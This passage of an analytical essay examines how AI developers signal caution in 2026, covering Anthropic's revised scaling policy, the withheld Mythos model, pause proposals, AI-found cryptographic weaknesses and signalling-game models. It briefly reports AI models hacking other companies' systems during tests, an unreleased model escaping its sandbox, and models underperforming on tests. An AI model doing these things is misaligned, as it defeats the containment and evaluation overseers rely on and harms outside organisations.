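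This was a fairly specific tied-hands signal. Anthropic could easily honor it as long as its safety work kept up, and breaking it would have been embarrassing. But Anthropic could also rewrite it, as it showed in 2025 with a smaller promise that Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* traced through successive versions of the policy. The 2023 version committed the company to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections in May 2025, its current policy lacked the detailed ASL-4 tests promised in the original. Anthropic replied that the 2023 version was outdated, that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked, and that the current policy did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4. The main version history did not mention that the commitment had been removed, although a linked document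 comparing the texts did.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pause commitment. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) begins with recommendations for the whole industry, then covers the company's own safety goals, in a "Frontier Safety Roadmap", and its risk reports, with a procedure for outside review. An appendix sets out commitments related to competitors. The old policy's trigger depended only on Anthropic's models and safeguards. Semafor reports that the new policy allows more flexible responses, and that a board member wrote of no longer "tying [ourselves] to the mast". An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic (2026) presented the revision as keeping what had worked while making its decisions more transparent and accountable.

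The board member's image resembles the theorists' phrase about tying hands, and it describes what the company gave up. A company that can rewrite its promise faces only the penalty for rewriting it. In an invented example, a company would lose 60 by breaking its promise or 15 by rewriting it, and would gain 40 by going ahead with a dangerous model. It would keep a promise it could not alter, but it will rewrite this one and come out 25 ahead. Outsiders who looked only at the penalty for a breach would have overestimated the strength of the signal fourfold. Anthropic's revision drew critical headlines, but a voluntary policy gives no regulator or customer the power to refuse a change.

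Rewriting a promise in public is still better than breaking it in secret, and Anthropic offered a way to get outside review in exchange. In April 2026, it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, the power to request outside review of Anthropic's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Past conduct is easier to check than plans, so an audience might reasonably prefer a modest promise with a reviewer to a strong one that only the company judges. But a reviewer who finds a serious danger can no longer point to a rule requiring Anthropic to stop.

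The episode also makes other companies' frameworks weaker evidence of their intentions, to the extent that those companies can amend them as freely. Legislation could make such promises harder to rewrite, and GovAI notes that these frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. But a company may keep one document for the law and another for itself. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for California's law alongside its own policy. He also doubts that a law could specify a risk report that a determined company would find hard to game.

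### Withholding Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic published a 244-page system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public. *The Deferral Trap* recounts that the company had judged the model too good at cyberattacks for a broad release. Anthropic gave access to selected technology partners under a scheme called Project Glasswing, so that defenders could prepare before similar abilities spread.

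Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a software engineer's critique of Anthropic, quotes Amodei's October estimate that by holding Mythos back from February to June, the company had probably given up "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months. If the lead was real, that is a much larger sacrifice than an ordinary testing delay. But Anthropic also used the announcement to tell potential customers and investors that it had built something extraordinary, so the publicity made up for some of the loss.

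Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, attributes the whole episode to publicity in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*. He objects that Anthropic simply added some guardrails later and put the model on sale. He compares the episode with 2019, when OpenAI called its GPT-2 model too dangerous to release in full. Amodei led the research team that built GPT-2, and he and several colleagues from that time went on to Anthropic.

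The later release is weaker evidence for this view than Marcus suggests. A company that wanted to give defenders a head start would also release the model eventually, once the head start was over and its safeguards had improved. If a developer announced in advance what test its safeguards had to pass, outsiders could at least see whether it kept to that standard when a release became profitable.

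Outsiders could confirm that Mythos was not on general sale, and the partners could try it themselves. The second check matters because a developer with a mediocre model could call it too dangerous to sell and lose very little. Observers can therefore credit Anthropic with restraint only if they first accept its claim about the model's capability. Good intentions also did not guarantee that Anthropic could control access. According to Tech Trenches, an unauthorised group gained access to the model on the day of the announcement.

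### Calls for everyone to slow down

In June 2026 Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described how far the company had handed AI development over to AI systems. It warned of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor. Anthropic supported a pause only if several well-resourced developers near the frontier, in more than one country, agreed to stop on the same terms (quoted in Fortune, 2026), and if there were a credible way to show that they had slowed. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*, the company reasoned that a developer pausing alone would mostly give the lead to whoever kept going.

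If a company expects its rivals to refuse, it can offer to slow down alongside them without giving anything up, even if it has no wish to slow down. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said that the call did not seem genuine to him and that Amodei wanted to continue at full speed. But a sincere company that feared falling behind would also make its offer depend on its rivals slowing down. The offer would be more informative if the company also spent money or gave up secrecy to help bring that about, for example by letting inspectors in before anyone else did.

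Other developers also took positions that required no immediate action from them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI argued in June that democratic governments must set the rules and that no single company should decide the pace. According to Semafor, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both suggested in February that no company could slow down alone without regulation. Demis Hassabis, who led Google DeepMind at the time, proposed a testing gate for new models in July.

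Over the summer several companies admitted that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, usually during tests. Such admissions are also signals, because they damage a company's reputation, and they are the best evidence of its honesty when they are voluntary. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the dates. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its AI had hacked the start-up Hugging Face, which had detected an intrusion a week earlier. Google disclosed on 18 September that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, after the Wall Street Journal had made inquiries. Anthropic reported three cases on 30 July after searching through 141,000 of its own test runs. Anthropic's disclosure looks like the most voluntary, although OpenAI's announcement nine days earlier had made it riskier for other developers to stay silent.

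In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had also suspended frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. In September, Altman told employees that OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside other leading developers, according to *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (Slashdot, 2026), a summary of a Bloomberg report. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A pause in training can free chips for paying customers, so a company in that position might have welcomed one without any concern for safety.

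Siddiqui also mentions warnings from former researchers and resignations by employees. A resignation over safety is a relatively strong signal about the employer, because people who resign give up a salary and often know things about the company that outsiders do not. Signing an open letter, as staff did that year in support of pacing AI development, requires less sacrifice, especially when the signer's chief executive agrees with it.

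In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI was now speeding up its own development and that the Hugging Face incident could have been catastrophic with more capable agents. His plan had three steps, and Anthropic committed to only the first, admitting embedded evaluators (outside assessors with employee-like access). The second required cooperation between companies in democratic countries, and the third between governments. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably. A favourable response is cheap talk until the company admits evaluators or accepts some other loss. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with following Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, but finds that neither company has delivered everything it promised.

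On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far AI may surpass people and said that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it. They also said that in September OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, despite the real competitive disadvantage and without knowing whether other developers had comparable standards. Tech Trenches objects that the statement includes no numerical threshold, timetable or enforcement body, so it contains nothing that OpenAI could clearly be caught breaking.

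OpenAI also offered one piece of evidence, a record of how its models' perplexity had changed over time. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and OpenAI regards it as a promising basis for shared limits. OpenAI may have given up some secrecy by publishing the figures, as the company says, but outsiders cannot verify them. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report based on TechCrunch's coverage, explains that this is because they come from OpenAI's internal code. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also conceded that such figures are hard to compare between developers and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning.

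Google kept releasing models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Anthropic's proposals, counts four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google may simply have judged its safeguards adequate. But because of its pace, a competitor that delays a release gives up more than it would if everyone had agreed to stop, which makes the delay more informative.

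### The voluntary actions in the November essay

On the day of OpenAI's statement, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and described steps that Anthropic had already taken alone. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* and CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* report most of these steps. The embedded evaluators were already working. The table covers the other actions.

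| Action | Kind of cost | Would a company indifferent to safety do it? | Could outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaying the next model's pretraining, the first stage of training, by at least six weeks | Installment while the delay lasts, sunk afterwards | Unlikely, unless engineering or hardware was late anyway | Barely: the dates come from Anthropic |
| Pausing the general release of new frontier models | Installment | Possibly, if it was short of chips | The pause, but not the reason |
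| Postponing one frontier model's full use inside the company | Installment, now partly sunk | Unlikely, because its own staff would lose a useful tool | No |
| Waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on more capable ones | Small installment; tied-hands only if someone could catch a breach | It could promise this and ignore it | Only with access to internal logs |
| Moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work | Installment, easy to reverse | On a smaller scale | Partly, through staff |
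| Building restricted computing clusters, fixing 18,000 security flaws and replacing outside software | Sunk, but largely an ordinary investment | Yes, to protect its product from theft | Only from inside |
| Assessing new training methods for safety before using them | Installment | Partly, for reliability | Only from inside |

Almost all of these are sunk or installment costs, so they do not increase the penalty for Anthropic if it changes course later. Anthropic also promised to extend the training delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January, but it will judge that progress itself. None of the costs is clearly reducible in Quek's sense, because nobody will repay the company for keeping its word.

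The six-week delay is the most informative signal if the dates are accurate. Amodei called it very substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. On those figures, six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but only between a ninth and a quarter of the lead over China. The real loss is probably smaller, because the staff and chips that would have gone into pretraining did not sit idle. Anthropic said that no security incident had prompted the delay. A precaution taken without an incident is better evidence of a company's intentions than a pause after one, like OpenAI's, which even a reckless developer might need to repair the damage. But it is also harder to confirm, because no outside event explains the timing.

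Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the delay had happened, since nobody outside saw the original date, but then supplies some evidence. In a prospectus filed on 26 October, before it sold shares to the public, Anthropic stated that it had recently delayed pretraining a new model by more than a month to protect its weights from theft. The critic believes that Anthropic did delay something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That risk is a tied-hands cost, which the essay alone lacked.

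The 14-day wait has weaker support. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic's own wait is less than a quarter as long as the one it would accept if everyone were bound. That is consistent with its argument that acting alone is expensive. But safety research is exempt, Anthropic decides what qualifies, and Tech Trenches finds no commitment to log or publish which work used the new model.

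The release pause also looks less severe given what Anthropic kept selling. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* notes that the company had kept releasing models in recent months, including updates to its top models, Mythos and Fable. Two of those updates came out on 9 November, three weeks before the essay.

### The self-interest objection

Critics offer several explanations for Anthropic's conduct that do not require any concern for safety. One is that warnings about danger help sell shares. Anthropic began trading on the stock market on 19 November after raising $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, says the shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay. Tech Trenches concludes that investors did not see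 the delay as a cost, and observes that all of the company's warnings this year have come close to a product launch or a financing event.

The share price is poor evidence for either side. Investors could already have read about the delay in the prospectus, and index funds had to buy the shares that day because the stock was joining a major index. The essay also came out after the share sale, and the prospectus had already warned buyers that safety measures could slow the company down and reduce its revenue. Anthropic had so many important dates that autumn that a warning was likely to fall near one by chance. It released models on 22 September and 9 November, filed its prospectus on 26 October and listed its shares on 19 November. About four in five of the days from 12 September to 30 November fall within ten days of one of these events. Tech Trenches admits it cannot prove that anyone timed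 the warnings.

Another explanation is that Anthropic wants rules that suit it. Karpf, who has long studied the manifestos of technology executives, argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit his company and that he will revise them if they hinder it. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of an AI video start-up, complains that rules for frontier developers let established companies set the terms for entering the market. Amodei's proposals would apply only to developers at or near the frontier, so they would exempt most start-ups but not one trying to catch up.

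The best evidence for this objection is a leaked draft bill, reported by Politico in October, that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. According to Tech Trenches, only the Commerce Department could have sought a court order against a model, and only if the model posed an imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The bill would also have overridden some state safety rules. In an essay six weeks later, Amodei supported an agency with the power to block models and said that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas. He also opposed weakening companies' liability for harm, a position that would leave Anthropic exposed to lawsuits. The company may have changed its mind after criticism of the bill, since one of its policy staff had promised to revise the language on state law. But when a company asks for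 less regulation in private than in public, the private request is probably the better guide to what it wants, because the company did not write it to impress the public.

A company in the lead also has a reason to want everyone to stop. Karpf describes Anthropic as currently winning the race, and a general slowdown would help preserve its lead. This explains Anthropic's support for coordinated limits better than it explains Anthropic delaying alone while Google releases new models. A company that cared only about its lead would call for coordinated limits but avoid delaying alone, unless the delay did it very little harm. Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions, since Amodei was not worried enough to postpone the share sale.

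A short calculation shows how little an action reveals when both motives would produce it. Suppose that an observer considers a company equally likely to be careful or purely self-interested. Bayes' rule gives the odds after the observer sees an action:

$$\frac{P(\text{careful} \mid \text{action})}{P(\text{self-interested} \mid \text{action})} = \frac{P(\text{careful})}{P(\text{self-interested})} \times \frac{P(\text{action} \mid \text{careful})}{P(\text{action} \mid \text{self-interested})}$$

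If a careful company would take an action 90% of the time and a self-interested one 60% of the time, seeing a company take the action raises the probability that it is careful only from 50% to 60%. If the self-interested company would take it just 10% of the time, the probability rises to 90%. Similarly, critics who show that a delay could have helped to sell shares weaken it as evidence of caution, but they do not make it evidence of greed, because a careful company would have delayed too. When both kinds of company would act alike, observers keep their existing beliefs. Karpf noticed this in reactions to the September essay, which readers who trusted Amodei took as responsible leadership and those who distrusted him as salesmanship.

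Amodei's own strategy, which he calls a "race to the top", makes the problem worse. He says that when candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If this works, it spreads good practices through the industry by making them profitable, but profitable practices attract careless companies as well as careful ones. Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates praise a practice only to seem a good fit.

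*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) suggests that regulators look for signals closely tied to reliable assurances that a company will behave well towards others. When a company has mixed motives, its choices are most informative where safety and profit conflict. Anthropic's record in such cases is uneven. It held Mythos back for months, but it dropped its pause commitment when competitors made that commitment harder to keep. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, similarly finds that the company sometimes does the right thing at substantial sacrifice and at other times disappoints him deeply.

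The training delay will soon provide another such case. If Anthropic begins pretraining in January as planned, outsiders will learn little. If it extends the delay while its rivals keep releasing models and its new shareholders grow impatient, it will be making a sacrifice that a company interested only in appearances would be much less willing to make.

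## How capability is shown, hidden and checked

How much Anthropic sacrifices by delaying its next model depends on how good that model would have been, so outsiders who want to judge its restraint must also judge its capability. A capability is easier to demonstrate than an intent but, as with Sobel's pianist, the lack of a capability is not. One success proves that a model can do something, but to prove that it can't, a developer would have to rule out success with every prompt and tool, after any further training, and over any number of attempts.

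A success shows only that the developer's staff, models and computers together could produce the result. A claim about how much of the work the model did needs its own evidence.

### Results that anyone can check

The best evidence of high capability is a result that is hard to find and easy to check. Computer-checked proofs in mathematics come close to this. A proof checker such as Lean is a program that checks each step of a proof, so readers don't have to trust the proof's author. OpenAI released several computer-checked proofs in late 2026. One, from 26 October, established that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions.

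A proof checker does not check whether the formal theorem means what its readers think it means. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, warns that Lean proofs are highly sensitive to how the theorem is formulated, and that checking the formulation often takes human experts. A committee of five outside experts accepted the Yang–Mills proof in November, but objected in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work it rests on. Proper credit matters for judging capability because the more groundwork people had already laid, the less the proof shows about what the model could do without them.

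Some attacks on codes are even easier to check. In July, Anthropic's *discovering cryptographic weaknesses* described how researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and to improve an attack on a reduced version of the widely used AES cipher. According to the post, the HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so Anthropic could share the code for anyone to confirm that it recovers keys and signs messages. The AES result is a subtler speed-up that outsiders can't check as easily.

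In October a Claude model solved an old puzzle about elliptic curves, the mathematical objects behind many secure internet connections. In 2000 the US standards institute, NIST, adopted a set of curves whose parameters came from "seed" numbers. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts that the National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explanation. Some people suspected that the agency had chosen them to create a secret weakness. The best available story was that an NSA employee, Jerry Solinas, had made the seeds by scrambling a joke sentence that he later forgot.

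According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Claude resolvió en 30 minutos un misterio* (2026), an Anthropic employee asked an internal model where the seeds came from, without giving it a hint, and had the answer in less than half an hour. The model set aside the joke sentence and tried random number generators available to a programmer in the 1990s. It wrote a program to compare 34 combinations of them with the published seeds and found that certain bits were always zero, a sign of the lrand48 generator. It then reconstructed the generator's internal state and ran it backwards to its starting values, which were clock times between May 1997 and April 1998.

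Checking how the seeds were generated takes far less ingenuity than working it out. In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda (2026) describes the whole procedure in a few sentences. The program starts the generator with the time, draws 20 bytes as a candidate seed, and draws again if the resulting curve is not valid. Valsorda, who had offered a bounty for the answer three years earlier, wrote his own version of the program to verify it. The seed of P-256, one of the most widely used curves, is the 1,842nd candidate drawn when the generator is started with the time 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997.

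Luck can't explain such a match. A seed is 160 bits long. Somebody who tried ten thousand candidates for every second of a year would hit a given random seed with a probability of about

$$\frac{3.2\times 10^{7} \times 10^{4}}{2^{160}} \approx \frac{2^{38}}{2^{160}} = 2^{-122}.$$

The answer is correct whether or not readers trust Anthropic, but the seeds don't verify the company's account of how it found the answer. Valsorda credits ten Anthropic employees by name with solving the riddle. Perhaps nine of them only checked the answer and wrote it up, but the seeds can't show that. They also don't show how much computing power the half hour took, or how many other old puzzles the staff had given the model without success. If a company tries fifty problems and publishes only the one it solved, its model is less capable than the announcement suggests.

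### Test scores and building sites

An independent test avoids this last problem, because the tester decides in advance which problems count and reports the failures too. The score is weaker evidence than a proof, since readers have to trust the tester, but it describes ordinary performance better than a single success. It can still mislead if the model saw the questions during training, or if the company serves its customers a different model from the one the tester received. The score is also only a minimum for what the model can do, because a tester with better tools or a larger budget might have got a higher score from the same model.

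When a company reports its own scores, it chooses the tests, the settings and the number of attempts. Suppose a model solves a certain type of problem on 10% of attempts. If the company gives it 20 independent attempts at each problem and counts any success, the score is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Both figures are accurate, but a reader who sees only the second will overestimate how often the model succeeds when a customer asks once.

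Companies also report capabilities they describe as dangerous. On 1 September OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that it would at first limit the model's most powerful cyber abilities to trusted testers. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) points out that both companies were then trying to convince Wall Street that they were growing fast while assuring governments that their models were not too risky. An announcement like this serves both purposes, so it is hard to say whether a company would be tempted to overstate or understate its model's capabilities. As with the withheld Mythos Preview, the trusted testers can at least check the claim.

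Data-centre construction is harder to fake than any benchmark score, and anyone with satellite pictures can follow it. But it is the weakest evidence about a model, because the chips may go to serving existing customers, and a rival with better methods may get more from fewer chips. A large new site suggests that a developer could train a bigger model in a year or two, but it is almost no evidence of what the developer's present models can do.

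### Claims that a model cannot do something

Failed attempts are poor evidence of a model's limits. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that testers ask a model to carry out a certain attack 300 times and it fails every time. They can state with 95% confidence that its success rate is below about 1%. But a model that succeeds once in 200 attempts on average would still fail all 300 attempts about 22% of the time, since 0.995³⁰⁰ is about 0.22. A criminal who tried the attack 1,000 times with that model would have a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

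This calculation favours the testers because it assumes that the criminal has no better method than they do. He might give the model specialised software, break the task into pieces or, if he has the weights, train the model further. Testers can reasonably claim that a model failed with particular tools, a particular budget and a particular amount of expert help, but this does not show that the model cannot do the task. A model may also perform below its ability during a test, in which case even careful testers will underestimate it.

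The limits of a developer's released models are also a poor guide to what the developer can do. The model that solved the seed puzzle was internal, and Anthropic and OpenAI made their more serious cryptographic discoveries while testing unreleased models. Somebody who tested every product on sale in November could have described those products accurately and still underestimated both companies. A developer that wanted to prove it lacked a capability would first have to prove that it had shown the testers everything.

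Inability can be proved in the rare case where someone can count everything an actor could have done, as with the seeds. In 2017 two cryptographers described how the NSA might have planted a weakness if it had 70 bits of freedom in choosing a seed, or about 2⁷⁰ possible choices. Valsorda calculates that even if the agency could have picked any second in 1997 and 1998, and any of the first 16 suitable candidates after it, it would have had barely 2³⁰ choices, and he concludes that this rules the technique out completely. He can count the choices because the procedure was so simple, whereas nobody can list all the prompts, tools and further training that might bring out an ability in an AI model.

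### Whether to reveal a capability

An actor that does have a capability must decide whether to reveal it. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) begins with Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which a Soviet machine that would destroy the world in response to an attack deters nobody because the Soviets haven't announced it yet. Green and Long's later article, *Conceal or Reveal*, examines "clandestine capabilities", which depend on secrecy to work. Adversaries may counter such a capability if a state reveals it, but if the state keeps it hidden, they won't know the real balance of power or be swayed by it.

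Most earlier scholars thought that states had few incentives to signal such capabilities. Green and Long qualify this for long peacetime competitions, in which a state may gain more from impressing its rival now than from surprising it in a war that may never come. They find states more willing to signal a capability when it can potentially be duplicated, presumably because exposing one version is then less of a loss, and when the adversary may be unable to counter it. An essay in War on the Rocks gives as successful examples the B-2 and F-117 stealth aircraft, which the United States unveiled late in the Cold War. The essay argues that such selective disclosures can make a rival doubt its own defences and waste money.

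Revealing a capability may also help others acquire it, a risk that Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) discuss in *Correspondence*, a response to the article. The risk is probably greater for AI than for aircraft. A rival that reads how a model broke a cipher can use the same mathematics that day, whereas building a stealth bomber after seeing a photograph of one takes years and a large industry. Even learning only that a weakness exists helps a rival, because it justifies the expense of looking for it.

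### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

The choice became a practical one in late 2026, when Anthropic had two sets of cryptographic findings and handled them very differently.

The first concerned lattices, the mathematics behind two new standards that are meant to withstand quantum computers. Knodel (2026) recounts in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that Anthropic shared this work privately with several cryptographers in November. Rumours spread anyway, and on 26 November *Nature* published a story speculating about a devastating breakthrough. Anthropic released the findings on 30 November, which allowed a newly formed group of respected cryptographers to examine them. The group concluded that the attack would need more computation than known attacks. One member, Christopher Peikert, even thought some lattice designs now looked more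 secure, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*.

The other findings are still secret. On 2 December the NSA (2026) urged operators of national security systems to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. It said frontier AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but named neither the companies nor the systems. On the same day, US agencies said there was no immediate and widespread threat. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how serious the matter was, and that Bitcoin fell sharply while cybersecurity shares rose sharply.

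Outsiders tried to work out the secret from the wording. In The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026), the investor Nic Carter suggests that either a laboratory had found a faster way for ordinary computers to solve the problems behind today's encryption, or the NSA was worried about the lattice result. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI ruled out the second explanation in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). They confirmed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet. These weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies had to disclose this because people might otherwise have stopped moving to the new standards, but any rival could then infer that the weaknesses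 were in older systems and search there.

The companies withheld their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries, so the public has to rely on people who have seen more, and those people are fairly convincing. Two competitors reported similar findings, and the NSA acted on them. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, a summary of press reports, quotes the technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who called the discovery new and valid. The companies also brought forward the migration of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. That is expensive, and a company that had invented the story would have little reason to hurry. But the government was urging everyone to migrate, and quantum computers were already a reason to do it, so the earlier date is weaker evidence than it seems.

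If the attack is practical, the companies could prove it without describing it, by recovering the secret key of a public test case. Anyone could check the key. But this would reveal which system was vulnerable before its users had replaced it. Publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the written-up result would be safer. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the document, but can later prove that the companies had written it by a certain date. It would not show the public whether the result was correct.

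Green and Long's two conditions help to explain why the companies revealed the weaknesses but hid the methods, a compromise that led to a week of confusion. Two laboratories had already found weaknesses separately, so others could probably do the same and secrecy would not last. The companies also wanted countermeasures, which the owner of a weapon would fear. But the methods would have helped attackers much more than defenders, because a bank can replace an algorithm without knowing how to break it.

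The NSA's interests were more divided, because it protects American systems and also gathers intelligence from foreign ones. The New York Times reported that the agency had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. HeadTopics gives a milder version, in which the work continues in small teams that coordinate closely with the agency. The NSA may have wanted to prevent leaks, to keep a useful weakness for itself, or both. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) notes that the companies appeared to confirm that they were continuing the research. They argued that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who defends such testing in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026).

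### Reading intent from capability

The same disclosure can look protective or threatening, depending on who hears it. An American bank learned in December that two companies had found a problem and were helping to fix it. A foreign government hearing the same news learned that two American companies could weaken encryption in current use and had told an agency whose work includes intercepting foreign communications. That government was probably not reassured when Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, described the cooperation as essential to America's commercial leadership and national security.

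Observers can learn more about intent from what an actor gives up by revealing a capability. The United States could still use its stealth bombers after unveiling them, so the unveiling was not evidence that it meant to hold back. Publishing the attack on HAWK, however, gave designers and potential users the chance to repair or abandon the scheme. Anthropic lost any advantage it might have had from keeping the attack secret, though this was a small sacrifice because HAWK protected no production systems.

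The NSA's public call to migrate falls somewhere in between. Foreign users of the old systems can follow the advice too, and every one that does becomes harder to spy on. An agency that cared only about exploiting the weaknesses would have preferred to stay silent, though the NSA may not have been able to keep them secret for long, since rumours were already spreading and other laboratories were likely to make the same discoveries. Migrating also doesn't protect messages already collected, and foreign governments will assume that the NSA, like the adversaries it warned about, is storing encrypted messages to read later.

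## Why costs may fail when the prize is very large

A foreign government that worries today about American companies breaking codes would have far more to fear if AI let one country dominate all the others. Patell and Guest, in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask whether the United States could reassure its rivals in that position, and they doubt that costly signals alone would be enough. Their argument has five premises:

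1. A state that alone possessed AI better than people at nearly all mental work might gain a decisive strategic advantage. It could then get its way by every means of power and keep that position indefinitely.
2. Its rivals could not be sure that it would respect their sovereignty.
3. A rival that expected to lose its sovereignty might attack first, even at the risk of nuclear war.
4. A state on its way to such power therefore wants to look harmless, whatever it intends.
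5. Once it had the power, no other state could punish it for breaking a promise.

Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, adds that other countries could accept a rival's AI if its owner could guarantee not to abuse it. They would then much rather share in the new wealth than risk a nuclear war.

The argument is about governments, although companies build the AI, because a government would probably be the one to use such power. Rivals may not distinguish between a company and its government anyway. Patell and Guest cite research showing that after Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the best human players of the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. If that view is common, an American company's promise will reassure a foreign government only as far as that government trusts Washington.

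Reassurance is especially hard when the prize is very large, partly because of what Patell and Guest call the power-shift problem. A signal sent today has to convince others about how a state will behave when it is much stronger. A sum that looks enormous now could be trivial to a country whose economy AI has multiplied. Yoder describes a rising state that behaves well until it is strong enough to stop doing so, but that case is milder because other states can usually still hurt it after it has risen. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts a nuclear standoff, in which the fear of retaliation restrains even an aggressive state, with a race in which the winner dominates completely and nobody can strike back.

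The second is the type-shift problem. Signalling theory normally assumes that a sender's type is fixed, but elections replace leaders, and the prospect of overwhelming power may change the leaders who stay. No official has ever held this kind of power, so we cannot judge from anyone's record how they would use it.

### Why sunk and installment costs don't separate the types

Patell and Guest model this as a three-step game. A leading state, either restrained or aggressive, sends a signal that costs it *m*. Its rival sees the signal and decides whether to attack. If it attacks, each side loses *c*. If it doesn't, the leading state gains decisive power and chooses whether to use it. An aggressive state gains $V_D$ by using it, and a restrained one gains nothing. If the leading state uses its power, the rival loses $V_B$, which is more than the *c* it would have lost in a war.

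Suppose that *m* is a sunk cost. A restrained state will pay at most *c*, since all it gets from being believed is that it avoids the war. An aggressive state also avoids the war, and later gets to dominate, so it will pay up to $c + V_D$. A signal that separated the two would have to satisfy

$$c + V_D \le m \le c,$$

which is impossible if domination is worth anything to the aggressive state. Installment costs fail for the same reason, since the state pays them whether or not it uses its power.

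The testing delay from Spence's theory breaks down in the same way. Each week of delay still costs the careful developer 10 and the reckless one 25, and being believed is still worth 100 to the careful one. But suppose that it is now worth 300 to the reckless one, which hopes to reach a dominant position before anyone interferes. To separate them, a delay of *d* weeks would need

$$25d > 300 \quad \text{and} \quad 10d \le 100, \quad \text{so} \quad d > 12 \quad \text{and} \quad d \le 10.$$

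No delay meets both conditions. By waiting eleven weeks, the reckless developer would lose 275 to gain a prize worth 300, while the careful one would lose 110 to gain a prize worth 100. Only the reckless developer would wait that long, so outsiders who took the longest delay as a sign of the most care would mistake the reckless developer for the careful one.

In this example, the window closes when being believed is worth 250 to the reckless developer, because its weekly cost is two and a half times the careful developer's. The states have no such window because Patell and Guest make the strong assumption that a given signal costs both types the same. Opening weapons laboratories to foreign inspectors, for example, would probably hurt an aggressive state more, because it has more to hide. But if domination were worth ten times what the war would cost, the signal would have to cost the aggressive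 state at least eleven times as much as the restrained one, and it is hard to think of a signal that would.

### How large a penalty has to be

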